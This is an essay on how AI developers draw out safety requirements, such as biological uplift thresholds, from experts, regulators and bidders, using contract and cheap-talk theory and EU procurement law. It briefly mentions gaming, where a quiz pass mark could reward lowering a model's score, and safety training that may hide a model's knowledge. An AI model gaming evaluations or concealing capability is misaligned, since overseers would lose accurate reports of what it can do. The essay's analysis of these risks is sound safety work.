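# Eliciting AI safety requirements from outside experts, regulators and bidders

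## Why a developer asks outsiders for safety requirements

An AI safety requirement specifies what an AI system, or the company developing it, must achieve to prevent some harm. A simple example is that the model must not give meaningful help to a novice making a biological weapon. Several of the companies that build the most capable models, known as "frontier" models, have adopted similar rules. The example is a reasonable statement of intent, but it is incomplete as a requirement because two honest engineers could test the same model and disagree about whether it had passed.

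They could disagree about the comparison, since a search engine and a textbook already help a novice somewhat. They could also disagree about whether a novice is someone with one college biology course or someone with a degree, and about how much help is "meaningful". The developer can guess at all of this, but a microbiologist who has taught beginners has a better idea of where they get stuck, a government agency may know who is trying, and a firm that runs trials on people knows how small a difference an affordable trial could detect.

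### The four parts of a requirement

A complete safety requirement specifies a harm, a measure, a test and a pass mark. The harm is the event to prevent. The measure is the quantity that tracks how close the system comes to causing it. The test is the procedure for measuring that quantity, including who takes part and what tools they have. The pass mark is the value that separates acceptable from unacceptable results. The biological example specifies only the harm. A plausible measure would be how much more novices can do with the model than without it, which specialists call "uplift". A plausible test would be a controlled trial, and the pass mark would be the largest uplift the developer is willing to accept.

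Elicitation means drawing out requirements from people who have knowledge or interests that the author of the requirements lacks. It normally proceeds in rounds, each made up of a draft or question, a response from outsiders, and a revision. A requirement is firm once it states all four parts and can change only by formal revision. A requirement can be firm in its wording and still be a bad one. For example, a developer could write a measure, a test and a pass mark that no model would ever fail.

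### Frontier safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Most requirements of this kind appear in a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on severe risks, thresholds and safeguards. These frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which stated safeguards become mandatory. For example, OpenAI promises to have strong safeguards in place before it releases a model that could help a novice build a weapon, but it does not promise never to train such a model.

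In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with such policies. Nine of the policies included capability thresholds. Sixteen companies had promised to publish a safety policy at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice calls for measurable risk tiers.

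People have wanted testable thresholds for about as long as the frameworks have existed. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which the UK government published days before it hosted the AI Safety Summit in 2023, recommended tying each threshold to specific observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. That comes close to asking for all four parts. The government conceded that the science of evaluation was too young for any set of tests to catch every risk reliably. It expected companies to narrow the gap by iteration, and to set thresholds in consultation with outside stakeholders, including governments. It called the document a snapshot and "not the final word", and the document had no force as policy, so it is best read as a record of what people hoped for in 2023.

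The later wordings of the biological threshold in the table show how far companies have got in defining it. The wordings for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from METR, Anthropic's comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Amazon's comes from the text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

| Developer | Help compared with what | Help to whom | How much help |
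|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Tools available in 2021 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A baseline without generative AI | Low to medium resourced actors | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Not stated | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly" |
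| Amazon (2025) | Other public research or tools | A "non-subject matter expert" | "Material" |

OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, while Amazon's changes with whatever the public can find. The two companies could therefore study the same model and reach different answers, and the gap would probably grow each year. OpenAI's wording may also be replaced. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains that wording.

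The wording matters even if the companies mean the same thing. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found the same general idea in the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic texts, but they saw little value in that agreement because vague phrasing gives an auditor nothing to check. They also quote Anthropic's statement about its lower biological threshold, written for the release of its model Claude Opus 4.7, that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold".

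### What it takes to finish the sentence

Amazon has done the most publicly to make such a sentence measurable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) starts with a version of the Amazon wording in the table and adds the missing parts one at a time. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The team combined Amazon staff with specialists from an outside firm, Nemesys Insights.

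For the biological arm, they defined a novice as someone who had passed at least one college-level course in microbiology or a related life science but had not completed a major or minor in the field. This excluded biology graduates, who would fit Anthropic's description of a basic technical background. The comparison was internet access through an ordinary search engine. Participants wrote attack plans for a scenario with at least 100 casualties. Some used the model from the start, some never used it, and some used it only to revise a plan they had written without it. Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model scored each stage for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

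The model's help counted as material if plans made with it beat the comparison plans on any one of these scores, both by a statistically significant margin (at the 5% level, corrected for the number of comparisons) and by at least 10% of the scale, which is one point on an eleven-point scale. Both conditions had to hold for plans written from scratch and for revised plans.

By this standard the model, a pre-release version, gave no material uplift in biology. The team also set a secondary threshold of 10% for the share of model-assisted plans that showed expert-quality instruction, and in biology the share was 19%. Gupta and colleagues judged uplift by the comparison with the search engine, which seems right if the worry is what the model adds. A more cautious author could have given more weight to the 19% figure and reported a worrying result from the same plans. Data about the model could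 not have supplied the 10% threshold, which the team chose after discussion with the subject experts.

OpenAI has instead set its marks on question-and-answer tests, which are cheaper to run. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a biology model that OpenAI released to approved organisations in October, lists a test of biorisk knowledge alongside others on laboratory troubleshooting and virology. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI built the knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and treats 80% as an indicative mark for "High" capability, the level at which its novice threshold is set. The model scored 78.3%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate knowledge that safety training might be hiding, the score rose to 85.0%. Whether the model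 reaches 80% therefore depends on how refusals are scored, and a requirement that gave the mark without the scoring rule would be incomplete.

Such a score is also an indirect measure of the harm. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report that sets "yellow lines" for several risks, likewise sets part of its biological line at 60.5%, the score of human experts on a knowledge test. Scores like these are quick to obtain and easy to compare, but knowing the answers is different from getting a novice through the laboratory work. Amazon's trial comes closer to measuring the harm, but nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were estimating whether they would have worked.

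### What the developer lacks

The developer's first difficulty is that it has to write its requirements before it knows what the model can do, because capabilities appear during training and sometimes come to light only in testing. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave this as one of their main reasons for thinking that frontier models need special treatment. The clearest recent case is OpenAI's handling of cyberattack risk. It first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the top level, "Critical". In August 2026 it announced that test results and expert assessments had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out that level for its model Astra. By 1 September, with more evidence, it believed that Astra met the threshold, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. Amazon's study also produced an unexpected result.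 Much earlier work had concentrated on biology, but it was the radiological arm that showed material uplift. Amazon changed the model's training and its content filters, and the results were below the thresholds when it retested.

Developers also lack some knowledge of the threat. AI companies hire biologists, but the relevant experience is scattered. Amazon's graders included people with doctorates in the relevant sciences and others with long careers in military, intelligence or police work on terrorism. Governments hold some of the knowledge, and it may be secret. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its policy, cited a report by the research organisation RAND for the view that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers "will likely require assistance from the national security community".

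Developers also ask outsiders because people who have run safety studies know what a developer can reasonably write into a requirement. A test that takes a year is of little use to a company that releases a model every few months. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk and found the results ambiguous, in part because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Amazon's team invited over 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants across its four domains. By contrast, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment by an outside biosecurity group that took 18 days from first access to final report.

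The missing knowledge may not exist anywhere. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common numerical floor for biological risk and gave up because the evidence was too thin. Most existing tests cover the stages of weapon-making where information is the obstacle, and there is no agreed test for the later physical stages. Anthropic reached a similar view as a developer. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Its current policy therefore leaves the choice of tests open and requires a "strong argument" that catastrophic misuse will not become significantly more likely. This reflects the state of the science, but somebody has to judge the argument, and Anthropic concedes that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Where nobody has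 the knowledge, asking outsiders can at most produce a better account of what to find out.

### Experts, regulators and bidders

Three sorts of outsider can help, and they differ in what they want as well as in what they know.

Outside experts know the threat and how a test can mislead. In the biological example, they can say who counts as a novice, which steps beginners fail at, and whether a written plan looks workable. They tend to want the danger they study taken seriously, and some want further work.

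Regulators know what the law requires, can observe several companies at once, and may have threat information that nobody else has. They want a rule that they can check and defend in public. They also have a better claim than a company, however expert, to say where a safety threshold should be set, because that is partly a decision about how much added risk other people should bear. UK officials gave this reason for consultation in 2023, saying that thresholds often concern costs and benefits that fall on society and not on the developer.

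Bidders are organisations competing for a contract to supply a safeguard, a test or an assessment. They know what they can build, how long it takes and what it costs. Each also has an interest in requirements that its own product meets, because these help it win the contract.

One organisation can play more than one of these roles. SecureBio specialises in biological threats and also provides the test. When it assessed GPT-6.2 Astra, it found that an early version with the external filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. This exchange resembles a round, in which an outsider responds and the developer revises, but OpenAI revised the model rather than the text of a requirement. Nemesys Insights contributed more to the text,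 since its specialists helped define the criteria that Amazon's study applied.

### Who is asking

A private developer that consults outsiders for its own purposes can choose whom to ask, keep the answers confidential and ignore them. It can also revise its policy quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It says the May version reworded its threshold for novel weapons to track the threat better. This speed is useful when the science is changing quickly, but it also shows that a formal revision process constrains a company only lightly when the company is revising its own rules.

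A regulator can bind every developer, but it sees the models from outside. Anderljung and colleagues argued that it would need disclosure rules, monitoring and whistleblower protection before it could target its requirements well. They wanted standards to come from processes with many stakeholders and quick iteration, but these aims conflict because hearing each additional participant takes time. A public buyer must also treat bidders equally, which limits what it may tell any one of them. EU law allows it to use a procedure called competitive dialogue to work out a solution with selected bidders before they submit final tenders. A company buying a test for itself generally has no duty to treat bidders equally. It may call the supplier it prefers, but it has to decide for itself how far to trust the advice.

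## Theory of incomplete requirements and self-interested advice

Economists have long studied how far a buyer should trust advice from people with a stake in the decision, and how much work to put into a specification before acting on it. Most of their examples involve firms and governments buying buildings and roads, but the models are simple enough to try on safety requirements. The worked examples below use made-up numbers.

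### How many rounds to hold

A contract is incomplete when it does not say what should happen in some situation that matters. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) models a buyer who can make a contract more complete by paying for a more detailed design. If the design leaves something out, the buyer has to renegotiate with the contractor later, which also costs money.

Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003) restate the model in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*. They write τ for the share of the necessary instructions that the buyer puts on paper, and treat it as the probability that the design will cover whatever happens. With probability 1 − τ, something comes up that the design does not cover, and the buyer gets less than the full value of the project. A higher τ costs more to write, and each increase costs more on a complex project than on a simple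 one. The buyer should therefore add detail until the next piece costs as much as it saves in expected renegotiation. The buyer reaches that point sooner on a complex project and so leaves more of the design unspecified.

Consultation, like design work, makes late changes to requirements less likely. Suppose a late change to a safety requirement would cost a developer 10, and the developer expects to need one with probability 0.6. Each round of consultation costs 1 and halves that probability.

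| Rounds | Cost of the rounds | Probability of a late change | Expected cost of a late change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 3.75 |

The third round saves only 0.75, less than it costs, so the developer should stop after two rounds and accept a 15% chance of needing a late change.

Late changes are expensive in construction. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimate that adapting highway paving contracts costs 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid. For an AI developer, a late change might mean retraining a filter, repeating a trial or postponing a release.

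The developer can also try to make late changes cheaper. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor has a strong reason to keep costs down, but the two sides haggle over each change. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer pays the contractor's costs plus a fee, so changes are easy to make but the contractor has little reason to economise. Bajari and Tadelis concluded that cost-plus contracts suit complex projects. In the example, if the developer could cut the cost of a late change from 10 to 4, one round would be enough and the total would fall to 2.2. A developer that expects to revise a test might therefore pay an assessor for its time rather than for a fixed protocol.

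### When capabilities change between rounds

The table assumes that the AI model stays the same while people discuss it. Suppose instead that a new capability appears after the first round and raises the probability of a late change from 0.3 to 0.5. The developer should then hold two more rounds, three in all, for a total of 4.25. If it had waited for the new capability before asking anyone, it would have started from a probability of 0.8 and held two rounds, for a total of 4. The total is higher without waiting because part of the first round dealt with a model that the developer no longer has.

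Slow rounds make this worse. If the developer keeps training while it consults, and each round lasts long enough for new capabilities to add 0.2 to the probability, the probability never falls below 0.4 however many rounds it holds. The first round only breaks even, and every later one loses money. This favours short rounds or a text that is easy to revise. Anthropic seems to have taken the second approach, with five policy versions in under five months, although easy revision also makes it easier to loosen the requirements.

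A developer may leave gaps on purpose for the same reason. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied contract theory to reward functions, the formulas used to score an AI system's behavior during training. They argued that a reward function, like a contract, is bound to be incomplete, because its designers cannot think of everything and some of what they care about is impossible to describe or measure in a usable way. They also discussed cases where the parties could write a complete contract but should not, because they expect better information later. The parties can then plan to renegotiate, or let a third party who will know more fill the gap.

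Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is about instructions to a machine, but it also shows what a written safety requirement may lack. A robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because the reward function does not cover vases. A human worker on the same terms would walk around it. Law, custom and concern for her reputation add an unwritten term to her contract, and she and her employer both know roughly what an outside judge would say.

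A frontier safety framework has less of this support. The people who apply it have common sense, but the company that wrote "meaningful" help into the text usually decides what "meaningful" covers. Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, say that incomplete contracts become hazardous when the stakes are high enough for a party to insist on the letter of the text and courts cannot settle the dispute quickly and knowledgeably. The days before a valuable release seem to meet both conditions.

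Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, drawing on earlier work on incentives, give a reason for developers to be cautious about filling every gap they can with a number. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less of the teaching that tests miss, so it may do better with a flat salary. Similarly, a pass mark on a biology quiz could reward a developer for lowering the model's quiz score, which may be easier than making the model less useful in a laboratory.

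The main objection to using the cost-of-rounds model for safety is that a bad requirement may go unnoticed until the harm occurs, and by then most of the cost may fall on people outside the company. On a building site, a bad drawing is usually discovered when a pipe meets a beam and work stops. Suppose that in the example others bear a further 30 from a late change, so that its full cost is 40. Four rounds now give the lowest total cost for everyone together, 5.5, but a developer that counts only its own 10 still stops at two. A regulator would then have good reason to demand more consultation than a company would choose.

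The inputs are also guesses. Nobody can say with much confidence how likely a requirement is to contain an unnoticed flaw, and a second round with the same experts may not halve that likelihood.

### What an interested adviser can credibly say

The rounds in the table reduce error because outsiders tell the developer something true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) examines how much an adviser can convey to a decision-maker when the adviser knows more and wants a somewhat different decision.

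Suppose a developer has to choose how strict a safeguard should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. It initially considers every value equally likely to be right. A biosecurity expert knows which value is right by the developer's standards but wants the safeguard to be 0.1 stricter. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between the chosen value and the value they want. The expert can say anything without penalty, and the developer cannot check it.

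An exact number from the expert is useless here, because the expert would add 0.1 if the developer believed it, and would add more if the developer then subtracted 0.1. But the expert can credibly say whether the right value is below or above 0.3. The developer then chooses the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the right value is exactly 0.3, the expert wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. If it is 0.25, the expert wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the expert does best by telling the truth.

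If the expert's bias is b, each range must be 4b wider than the one below it, or the expert would gain by misreporting at the boundary. With N ranges, these increases total 2N(N−1)b. The whole scale has length 1 and the lowest range must have some width, so N has to satisfy 2N(N−1)b < 1. A bias of 0.1 allows at most two messages, and a bias of 0.02 allows at most five, with boundaries at 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.64. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the expert can convey nothing.

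Even two messages remove about 63% of the loss that the developer would expect if it chose without advice, and five remove about 92%. Crawford and Sobel proved under broader assumptions that the adviser in effect reports only the range that contains the truth. They also showed that if both sides settle on the most informative way of talking, the person taking the advice does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

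The ranges are also uneven in width. An expert who leans towards caution can be precise about low risks but only vague about high ones, so the developer learns more from that expert's reassurance than from the same expert's alarm. The alarm is less precise but not false. In the example, the right value averages 0.65 whenever the expert says "above 0.3". The pattern reverses for a bidder or lobbyist who wants a looser rule, and the developer learns more from an admission that the rule should be strict.

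### More advisers, and evidence they can show

Asking several experts helps in theory, provided they know the same things, because the developer can then compare their answers. The developer can also ask each expert about matters where that expert's interests align with its own. A bidder, for example, might be candid about how long a trial takes but much less so about what the pass mark should be.

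In *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Vespa and Wilson ran a laboratory game with more than one adviser and more than one unknown. In theory, the advisers in such a game can reveal everything they know. In some settings they did, but usually they revealed only part of it. They exaggerated, and the people they advised used various rules of thumb to interpret the advice. A developer that consults many interested parties should probably expect a good deal of exaggeration that does not cancel out.

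The result is worse when the knowledge is scattered. *Decentralized Advice*, by Feddersen and Gradwohl, models advisers who each hold a different piece of the answer, where the meaning of one piece depends on the others. In the model, these advisers convey nothing to a single listener but can convey everything to several. Knowledge of biological threats seems to be divided in a similar way, with the laboratory scientist, the former intelligence officer and the trial designer each holding part of it. The model suggests that the audience for advice matters as well as the number of advisers, and the paper applies it to whether advisory committees should work in the open. The result is stylised, though, and does not show that private interviews are worthless.

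Checkable evidence changes the problem more fundamentally, because advisers can then withhold information but cannot lie about it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts an older approach, which assumes this, with Crawford and Sobel's. Suppose an assessor says its test can detect a small effect, and the developer knows the assessor has run a pilot. If the pilot went well, the assessor will show the data. If the assessor shows no data, the developer can infer that the pilot went badly. An assessor with a middling result therefore has reason to show it too, to avoid being taken for one with a terrible result, and assessors end up disclosing nearly everything.

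This argument depends on the developer knowing that the evidence exists and that the adviser is free to share it. A government agency may hold threat information that it cannot legally share, so the developer can infer very little from its silence. The same is true of an expert bound by another company's confidentiality terms. Developers should therefore ask for data and protocols where they can, and find out in advance who is unable to provide them.

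Real experts may also be more honest than the adviser in the model. People tend to dislike lying even when they would benefit from it, which is the starting point of Kartik's paper, and an expert a developer consults every year has a reputation to protect. The model also assumes that the developer knows the size and direction of the bias. In practice, a developer may be unable to tell an expert biased toward caution from one who is right about a large danger. If it discounts every warning as self-interest, it will ignore warnings about real dangers too.

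### Why bidders keep ideas to themselves

A bidder may know a better way to run a test and say nothing about it. Suppose three equally matched firms compete for a contract worth a profit of 12 to the winner. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so its expected profit is 4. One firm could spend 2 to develop a better test method, which would raise its chance to 0.6 and its expected profit to 7.2. The gain is 3.2, or 1.2 after the cost of development.

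If the developer likes the method and writes it into the requirement for everyone, the firm's chance drops back to one in three and it has lost the 2 that it spent. A firm that foresees this will not develop the method or, if it already has, will stay silent during the discussions and save it for its final tender. The investment no longer pays off if the firm thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that its rivals will see the method. EU law restricts what a public buyer may reveal about a bidder's solution, and HM Treasury's *Review of Competitive Dialogue* lists "cherry picking and bid convergence" among its key areas of concern.

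Bidders can also profit from the buyer's mistakes. In *Procurement with Unforeseen Contingencies*, Herweg and Schmidt (2018) modelled sellers who spot flaws in a buyer's design. Suppose a developer invites bids for a trial and forgets to say how to score a model's refusals. Leaving the flaw in would cost the developer 10. Correcting it costs 2 before the award and 5 afterwards, when the assessor has recruited participants. A bidder who points out the flaw early gets nothing, because explaining it gives the information away. If the bidder instead keeps quiet and wins, it can raise the flaw when the developer can no longer easily turn to anyone else, and it makes 2.5 if the two sides split the remaining saving of 5 equally.

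The developer loses more than the extra cost of the late correction. A less efficient firm that has seen the flaw can bid low because it expects that 2.5, and so beat a better firm that hasn't seen it. If the less efficient firm loses anyway, nobody mentions the flaw and the trial goes ahead without a correction.

Herweg and Schmidt admit that the evidence is mostly anecdotal, since no contractor will confess to having hidden a flaw. Several construction companies told Schmidt that only the flaws in a public project interested them, because competition left no profit in the parts that the buyer had specified well. At Berlin's new airport, the plans made several escalators two feet too short. The contractor pointed this out after it had won and asked a high price to fix it. The airport company refused and accused the contractor of deliberately withholding the information. The escalators went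 in at the planned length, with three steps added to reach the floor. An honest contractor could also have noticed the error late, so such cases prove little about motive.

### Paying for what bidders know

Herweg and Schmidt propose to separate the search for flaws from price competition. Before the auction, every seller reports flaws to an independent arbitrator. If only one seller reports a flaw, the arbitrator pays that seller the profit it would have made by hiding the flaw, which is 2.5 in the example. If two sellers report it, neither gets anything. This seems fair, since two firms that both knew of the flaw would have competed away that profit in the auction. The buyer then corrects the design, and the sellers compete on price for the improved version.

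The buyer does not need to know in advance what the flaws might be, which greatly helps anyone writing a safety requirement. But the arbitrator has to recognise a flaw when someone points to it and estimate what it would have cost. An arbitrator could do this for a missing scoring rule, but probably not for a claim that the threshold is in the wrong place, because competent specialists still disagree about how to measure the harm.

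A buyer can instead share the best idea with all the bidders and give the firm that proposed it an advantage in the competition. In the example, the firm recovers its development cost if the advantage raises its chance of winning to at least 0.5. A firm that already has the method and could keep it for its final tender would want a chance of 0.6.

Camboni, Corazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Procuring Innovation Through Bid Preference*, tried this in a laboratory. Subjects worked in pairs, and each first chose a level of innovation, at a cost that rose with the square of that level. The more innovative project went forward, and both subjects then bid for the right to carry it out. In one version, the lower bid won. In the other, the experimenters multiplied the rival's bid by 1.5 before comparing the two, so the innovator could win even with a higher bid.

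The advantage led subjects to invest more, though by less than theory predicts. Theory also predicts that the buyer will pay more, because the innovator faces weaker competition, but Camboni and colleagues found no significant difference in price. They attribute this to how subjects treated money they had already spent. Subjects who had invested more asked for higher prices, especially when there was no advantage. Experienced firms may not behave this way, which is a reason not to count on getting more innovation at no extra price outside the laboratory. The computer also had an exact value for how innovative each project was, whereas a developer comparing two ideas for a safety test would have to judge.

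A private developer can do something simpler and negotiate with one supplier it trusts. In a sealed-bid auction the buyer learns little from a seller beyond the bid, while in a negotiation the two can discuss the design before they sign. Bajari and colleagues found that buyers of private building projects in Northern California negotiated 44% of contracts and put only 18% out to open bidding, and that they were more likely to negotiate when projects were more complex. Public buyers in the same region used competitive bidding for 97% of their contracts. The pattern is consistent with buyers wanting the contractor's advice, but it would also arise if they only wanted a contract that was easier to change.

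The disclosure model probably understates how much bidders will say, because it leaves out their interest in requirements that suit their own products. Bidders will probably talk freely about features that favour them and say little about ideas that a rival could copy. Trust and the hope of repeat business may lead them to share more, but a developer that hears many suggestions may still not have heard the best ones.

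### Predictions that records can test

These models suggest patterns to look for in the records of real consultations. If early rounds remove most of the error, successive drafts would change less each time, except after a jump in AI capability. Interested parties would exaggerate in predictable directions, and their most useful comments would be those that go against their interests. Bidders would share more ideas when the buyer protects or pays for them.

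The models cannot show how biased a particular expert is, or how much a round on biological risk reduces the chance of a costly revision. Drafts may also stop changing because everyone has grown tired, or because the people who knew about the remaining problem never took part.

They also conflict on how open a developer should be. Sharing every comment with every participant makes it easier for experts to correct one another, and in Feddersen and Gradwohl's model a wider audience can make scattered knowledge usable. But sharing also gives a bidder a good reason to withhold its best idea. A developer that wants help from both groups may have to consult them separately, discussing the threat openly and the proposed solutions confidentially.

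## How procurement law lets buyers develop requirements with bidders

Competitive dialogue, part of EU law since 2004, is for public buyers that know what they need but not how to get it. The buyer gives every bidder the same account of its needs and discusses each bidder's solution in private. This resembles the arrangement that performs better in the economic models, where threats are shared openly and solutions are kept confidential. The legal texts set out what a buyer must do, but they aren't evidence that buyers comply or end up with better requirements. They also bind only public buyers, so a private developer would have to promise bidders the same protection, preferably in a contract.

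### Why the EU created competitive dialogue

The older EU directives let a public buyer negotiate with bidders only in a fixed list of cases, which left too little room for very complex projects. The European Parliament and Council added a procedure called competitive dialogue in *Directive 2004/18/EC* (2004). The European Commission's *Explanatory Note* (2005) gives the example of an authority that wants to connect the two banks of a river. The authority can write a good specification for a bridge or for a tunnel but cannot tell which would serve it better. A developer choosing between a content filter and a system that admits only vetted users is in much the same position.

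Under the 2004 rules, a buyer could use competitive dialogue only if it was objectively unable to define the technical means, or the legal and financial structure, of the project. A buyer that could have worked these out with reasonable diligence did not qualify. Some proposed amendments would also have ruled out dialogue where a design contest or a paid study could have solved the problem first. Legislators rejected this, partly because holding two competitions would take longer, and partly because the firm that did the study might have to stay out of the main competition, which could leave too few bidders.

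The Parliament and Council replaced these rules with *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014), which is still in force. A buyer may now use competitive dialogue if, for example, it needs design or innovation, if the contract is too complex or risky to award without negotiation, or if it cannot write precise technical specifications from existing standards. A safeguard against biological misuse would probably qualify on the last ground alone, because few agreed tests exist. Telles and Butler (2014), in *Public Procurement Award Procedures in Directive 2014/24/EU*, class the procedure as "special" because the buyer must still meet one of the directive's grounds. They note that each member state must now make it available, whereas the 2004 directive left the choice to national governments.

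### From the notice to the final tender

The buyer first publishes a contract notice. Article 30 (*Competitive dialogue*) of the 2014 directive requires the buyer to set out its needs and requirements in the notice and define them there or in an accompanying descriptive document. The same documents must contain the award criteria for comparing tenders and an indicative timetable. Firms then have at least 30 days to ask to take part. The buyer checks their qualifications and may limit the number it invites, normally to no fewer than three.

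The award criteria are hard to write because the buyer must choose them before seeing any solution, and they must work for every type of solution. For a transport system, the Commission suggested cost, capacity, safety and comfort, which apply equally to trams and buses. A buyer that cannot give exact weights may list the criteria in order of importance. In the Commission's view, the buyer may not change the criteria or their order after inviting firms to the dialogue. By then it may know what each firm is offering and could choose criteria that favour one of them.

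The dialogue can cover every aspect of the contract, including price and who bears which risk. Article 30 leaves the number and format of the meetings to the buyer. In *Competitive Dialogue and Competitive Procedure with Negotiation*, a set of training slides for public buyers, Burnett and Oder (2022) expect almost every dialogue to need more than one phase. They recommend clear objectives for each phase, interim written submissions, feedback on those submissions, and a record of each decision and the reasons for it. They also suggest opening with the buyer's preferred specification, which gives bidders something definite to criticise.

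If the notice provided for it, the buyer may drop solutions between stages by applying the published criteria. It should keep enough for genuine competition at the end, if enough suitable ones exist. It must continue the dialogue until it can identify at least one solution that can meet its needs. Then it declares the dialogue closed and asks each remaining firm for a complete final tender.

In a competitive dialogue, each firm normally tenders on its own solution, so the buyer does not usually issue a new specification at the end. This limits the procedure's use for writing safety requirements. It works well for finding means, such as a filter or an access system, but the buyer has to define the need at the start. For a safeguard, the need includes the harm and probably the pass mark, so the buyer needs some idea of how much uplift to accept before opening the dialogue.

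After final tenders arrive, the buyer can ask firms to clarify, specify and optimise them. These changes may not alter essential aspects of the tender or the procurement where that would be likely to distort competition or discriminate. Unlike the 2004 text, the 2014 text explicitly includes the needs and requirements in the notice among these essential aspects.

Under the 2004 directive, the buyer could ask the winning bidder only to clarify aspects of its tender or confirm its commitments. The Commission stressed that the legislators had rejected proposals to allow negotiation with the winner alone. The 2014 directive lets the buyer negotiate with the winner to confirm financial commitments and finalise terms, provided this does not materially change the essentials.

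### What bidders may learn about one another

Equal treatment in the dialogue means the buyer may not give out information in a way that gives some participants an advantage over others. The conversations can still differ. A firm selling a filter and a firm selling identity checks will raise different questions, and the buyer can answer each. But if an answer changes what the buyer needs or how it will judge the tenders, every participant should have it. Under Article 47, a buyer that makes significant changes to the procurement documents must also extend the deadline for tenders in proportion to the change.

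A second rule bars the buyer from revealing one participant's solution or other confidential information to the others without that participant's agreement. Since 2014 the agreement has had to name the specific information to be shared, so a general waiver is not enough. Before that, in 2005, the Commission had thought that a buyer could state in its notice that any firm accepting the invitation consented to disclosure. A firm would then have had to give up its secrets or stay away.

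The Commission called the danger "cherry-picking", meaning one participant's use of another's ideas. Many useful ideas have no patent or other formal protection, and competitive dialogue was the only award procedure in the 2004 directive that protected such ideas. Firms that expect rivals to see their ideas have reason to withhold them. It is less clear how often buyers had passed one firm's ideas to another. None of the complaints the Commission had handled about other negotiated procedures, which lacked this protection, concerned cherry-picking. The practice may have been rare, or the firms whose ideas were taken may never have found out.

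The protection also makes it hard to combine ideas. If one bidder has the best filter and another has the best way of checking users, the buyer cannot ask everyone to bid on a combination of the two unless both firms agree. This could make the final system less safe, because different safeguards often catch different kinds of misuse. The buyer can try to pay the firms for their consent, since Article 30 allows prizes and payments to participants. The Commission regarded that provision as more a signal than a new power, because nothing had prevented such payments before.

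Buyers can also find it hard to tell a solution from a need. Burnett and Oder point out that the directive does not define "solution", and they leave open how much scope a buyer has to merge solutions. Suppose a bidder reveals a model attack that the buyer had never considered. The buyer would like to put the attack in its requirement because it is a fact about the threat, but doing so may also give away what the bidder's product does. A cautious buyer would ask the bidder to approve the exact wording.

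### When an adviser becomes a bidder

A buyer that is not ready to define its needs can consult the market before it opens a tender. Article 40 lets it take advice from independent experts, public authorities or possible suppliers and use it to plan the procurement, as long as this does not distort competition or breach the principles of non-discrimination and transparency. Outsiders can most easily influence the choice of harm, measure and pass mark at this stage, because the buyer has not yet committed itself to anything.

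A supplier that advises at this stage has an interest in a specification that suits its own product, and it may learn things that its rivals do not know. The law firm CMS, in its guide *Europe*, adds that bringing suppliers together can make collusion easier. If the adviser later bids, Article 41 requires the buyer to give the other bidders the relevant information it exchanged with the adviser and enough time to prepare their tenders. The buyer may exclude the adviser only if there is no other way to ensure equal treatment, and only after giving the adviser a chance to prove that its involvement cannot distort competition.

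These rules follow the EU Court of Justice's 2005 judgment in *Fabricom*. Belgium had barred anyone who had carried out research, experiments, studies or development for a public contract from bidding for it. The Court accepted that such a firm might have an advantage in preparing its bid, and might have shaped the contract in its own favour without intending to. Belgium therefore did not have to treat it the same as other bidders. But an automatic ban went too far because it gave the firm no chance to show that its earlier work posed no problem in the particular case.

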